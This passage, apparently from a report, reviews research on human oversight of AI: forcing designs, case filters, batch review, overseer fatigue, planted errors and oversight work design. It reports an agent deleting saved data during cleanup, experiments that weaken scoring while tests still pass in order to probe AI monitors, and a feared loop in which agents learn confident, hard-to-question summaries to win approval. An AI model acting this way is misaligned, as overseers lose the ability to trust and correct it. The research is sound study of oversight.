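Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for people who enjoy demanding thinking and people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it got both the ingredient and the replacement right in 11% of cases with a forcing design and 2% without. For the others, the figures were 6% and 3%, which is not a clear difference. However, both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone.

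Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. They failed particularly for people who get less enjoyment from demanding thinking. The same paper reports that in five other studies, with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone, so making answers easier to check may be another approach.

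A designer could therefore make checking easier instead of making acceptance slower. For example, the insurance software could show the policy clause and the line in the medical report that a denial depends on. The reviewer could compare the two in seconds, although she would still miss an error caused by something elsewhere in the file.

### Sending people fewer cases

A filter can send people only the cases in which the AI is uncertain or a mistake would be serious. This saves them most of the effort of noticing when to intervene. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists start with the findings on which the AI is least certain, since they agreed with it more as its confidence rose. Selecting cases by stakes is simpler because it requires only a measure of how much depends on each case, such as the value of a claim.

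Suppose, as before, that a filter sends the insurance reviewer 42 of the day's 400 claims, including six of the eight that the AI got wrong. One in seven of the claims she reviews is now wrong, instead of one in 50, so she has a much better reason to read carefully. But the other two errors are among the 358 claims she never sees. If the filter relies on the AI's own confidence, those are errors the AI was confident about.

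The insurer could look for errors the filter misses by replacing five of the reviewer's 42 daily claims with random ones from the rest. Even if she recognised every error, she would find a missed one only about every 36 working days on average (5 × 2/358 = 0.028 a day). The insurer would need most of a year to estimate how many errors the filter misses, and the AI system may have changed by then.

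Every claim the reviewer gets is now difficult, so a day with 42 of them may tire her more than a day with a mixture. She also sees few of the ordinary claims that would help her recognise an unusual one. If the AI improves until the filter sends her only one claim a week, she will be in the position Bainbridge described, handling the hardest cases with little practice.

Batch review saves effort by showing related actions together. Mitchell and colleagues propose that an AI agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes at once. If an agent renames a column in 30 files, the user can check one list instead of approving 30 edits. Mitchell and colleagues report no tests of the idea. Its value probably depends on whether people still look at the individual items, and Zalando's pricing managers did not. Reviewing an agent's plan may save effort in a similar way, but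 in He and colleagues' experiment, people who could edit the plan did not get clearly better results overall.

Automated checks can replace routine approvals, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for properties that can be checked without judgment. For example, software can reliably tell whether an agent has changed a file outside the project folder. Decisions that are technically correct but unwelcome to the user are harder to detect.

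*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors that review an agent's work and pick out decisions the user should verify. One test used about 100 real programming sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. The monitors saw only what had happened before the objection. The researchers also developed a way to sort the evidence by activity, which improved most results across eight AI models, but no model scored above 0.61 on any measure in this test, where 1 is perfect.

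In another experiment, Sun and colleagues changed five behaviours in each program while keeping its existing tests passing. One change loosened how answers were scored, which altered the meaning of the score. The best result on any measure in this experiment was 0.73. Newer models may do better, but a user who reads only what these monitors select would miss a substantial share of the decisions she cares about. She may also stop looking for them because the list appears complete.

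### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Reviewing fewer, better-chosen cases doesn't keep a person alert all day or skilled over many years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current AI agents make it harder to stay alert and to stay skilled, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users must pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, following a long stream of output and foreseeing its consequences. As they get tired, they rely on shortcuts, and as they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they need to check it.

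Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train the next version of an agent on them. If tired users approve any summary that sounds confident and is easy to skim, the agent learns to produce confident, simplified summaries, which are harder to question. They present this as a risk and report no measurements of it.

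Their paper takes a position and contains no experiments. Its main practical contribution is an inventory of remedies in six categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own view first, choosing when to see the AI output, or answering a question such as what an approval assumes |
| Choice of decisions | Limits on what an agent may do alone, batch review, automated checks |
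| Monitoring of the oversight | Tracking review times and rates of disagreement, planting errors, auditing past decisions |
| Training | Doing the task without AI, learning the AI's typical errors, recognising one's own fatigue |
| Scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Role design | Choosing overseers who know the subject and gain nothing from approval, and removing targets for volume |

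Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several remedies because some, such as breaks and planted errors, work even when overseers can no longer tell that their judgment is getting worse.

The paper answers three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. It also cites brain measurements of people writing essays with AI, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent.

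Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would solve only part of the problem, because users rarely study explanations closely and may trust the AI more simply because it provides them. No display can remove the fatigue of a long session or give users expertise they lack.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that laws and safety policies rely on human oversight now, and that nobody has demonstrated the advances needed to do without it. They are answering the most ambitious objection, which is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's intentions that nobody needs to oversee them. Training on users' approval can't replace oversight either, if the users giving that approval are tired.

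The evidence for their main claim is uneven. Research on vigilance and the experiment with dangerous commands both suggest that people's attention declines within a session. A lasting loss of skill is less certain, since the two larger colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. Employers therefore have good reason to limit the length of review sessions now, but weaker evidence about how much practice without AI their staff need.

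### Breaks, planted errors and adaptive automation

The inventory includes breaks, which vigilance research supports, and two forms of rotation. A person can switch to a different task, which relieves the monotony, or do the same task without AI, which also keeps her in practice. Working without AI costs the employer more because it is slower.

Planted errors, known as canaries, test whether a reviewer is still paying attention. The insurer could add a few claims with known mistakes to her queue and give her a break or a different task when she misses them. It would have to make sure none of the planted decisions reached a customer.

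A supervisor can't learn much about a reviewer from a few planted errors. Suppose the supervisor steps in after two misses in a row. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors would miss two in a row 4% of the time, while a tired reviewer whose rate has dropped to 40% would do so 36% of the time. The supervisor would therefore fail to step in for the tired reviewer in almost two out of three tests. With ten planted errors, the two reviewers would catch eight and four on average, a difference that is easier to detect.

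Planted errors may also directly help reviewers catch real ones. If reviewers miss errors partly because they become reluctant to report them, more frequent errors give them a reason to keep reporting. The brief improvement after visible failures in *Looks Fine to Me* is weak evidence for this.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results in performance reviews, and reviewers might then learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. Review times can also be misleading, since a reviewer can leave a claim open while doing something else.

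Adaptive automation adjusts the machine's share of the work to the person's workload. A robotaxi system might answer simple questions itself when five cars are waiting for help, but send them to the human assistant when few are. In principle, this reduces her effort when she has too much to do and keeps her involved when she has too little. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that AI agents could similarly observe a user's behaviour and adjust how they involve her.

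The system needs a dependable measure of workload, and the usual measures often disagree. If it relies on how quickly the assistant answers, it can't easily tell whether she is bored or overloaded, because either could slow her down, and the two require opposite responses. Each time it gives her a task back, she has to catch up, as a driver does when taking back control from an automated car. Frequent handovers could therefore create more work than they save, and she would need a clear display of which tasks are hers.

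### Oversight as a job

An interface's design also influences what people think their job is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 experienced graders, in groups of three, to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began to mark every answer themselves and compare their marks with the AI's. They later called this inefficient, and some said it made them feel frustrated, bored or useless.

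The groups then designed better interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each test, so the overseer would change only the marks she thought wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, this changes her role from a gate to a switch. One group separated finding errors from correcting them, because correcting marks drew people back into marking. Others sorted answers by the AI's confidence or added reminders to take a break or finish on time.

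Faas and colleagues derived twelve considerations for designers from the workshops and a theory of work design. The considerations cover whether the work is stimulating, whether people can master it, how much autonomy they have, how it connects them with others, and whether the demands are tolerable. The workshops did not test the paper designs.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) later tried out some of these ideas in a three-month field study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. An AI tutor helped 159 students with their exercises in 2,493 interactions. Each human tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on how the AI should have behaved. The workload stayed manageable because the tutors read the logs afterwards and could skip most conversations. But they found the work repetitive and couldn't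 tell whether their comments changed anything.

After about two months, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | They valued the control and could pick more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | They valued it, and one described a sense of community |
| Comments on the quality of their feedback | Useful, but they wanted them more often |
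| One revision of the AI's instructions, based on their feedback | It made the purpose clearer, but they wanted continuous changes |
| Saving conversations for later | They discussed it little, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some found it a more direct way to intervene, but students couldn't reply |

The tutors used the new version for only about three weeks, near the end of term. Afterwards, all but one rated their mastery of the task higher, but all but one also rated their connection with other people the same or lower, even though they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page had made them more aware of what was missing. With eight tutors, the ratings can only illustrate what they said in discussions. The study examined how the work felt, not how many AI errors the tutors found.

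No change to the interface removed the tutors' doubt about whether their work mattered, and one said the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". Their comments changed the AI only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality first. The tutors also disagreed about what the AI should do, and one noticed that he had criticised opposite things in different conversations. An interface can show these disagreements, but somebody with authority over the course has to settle them.
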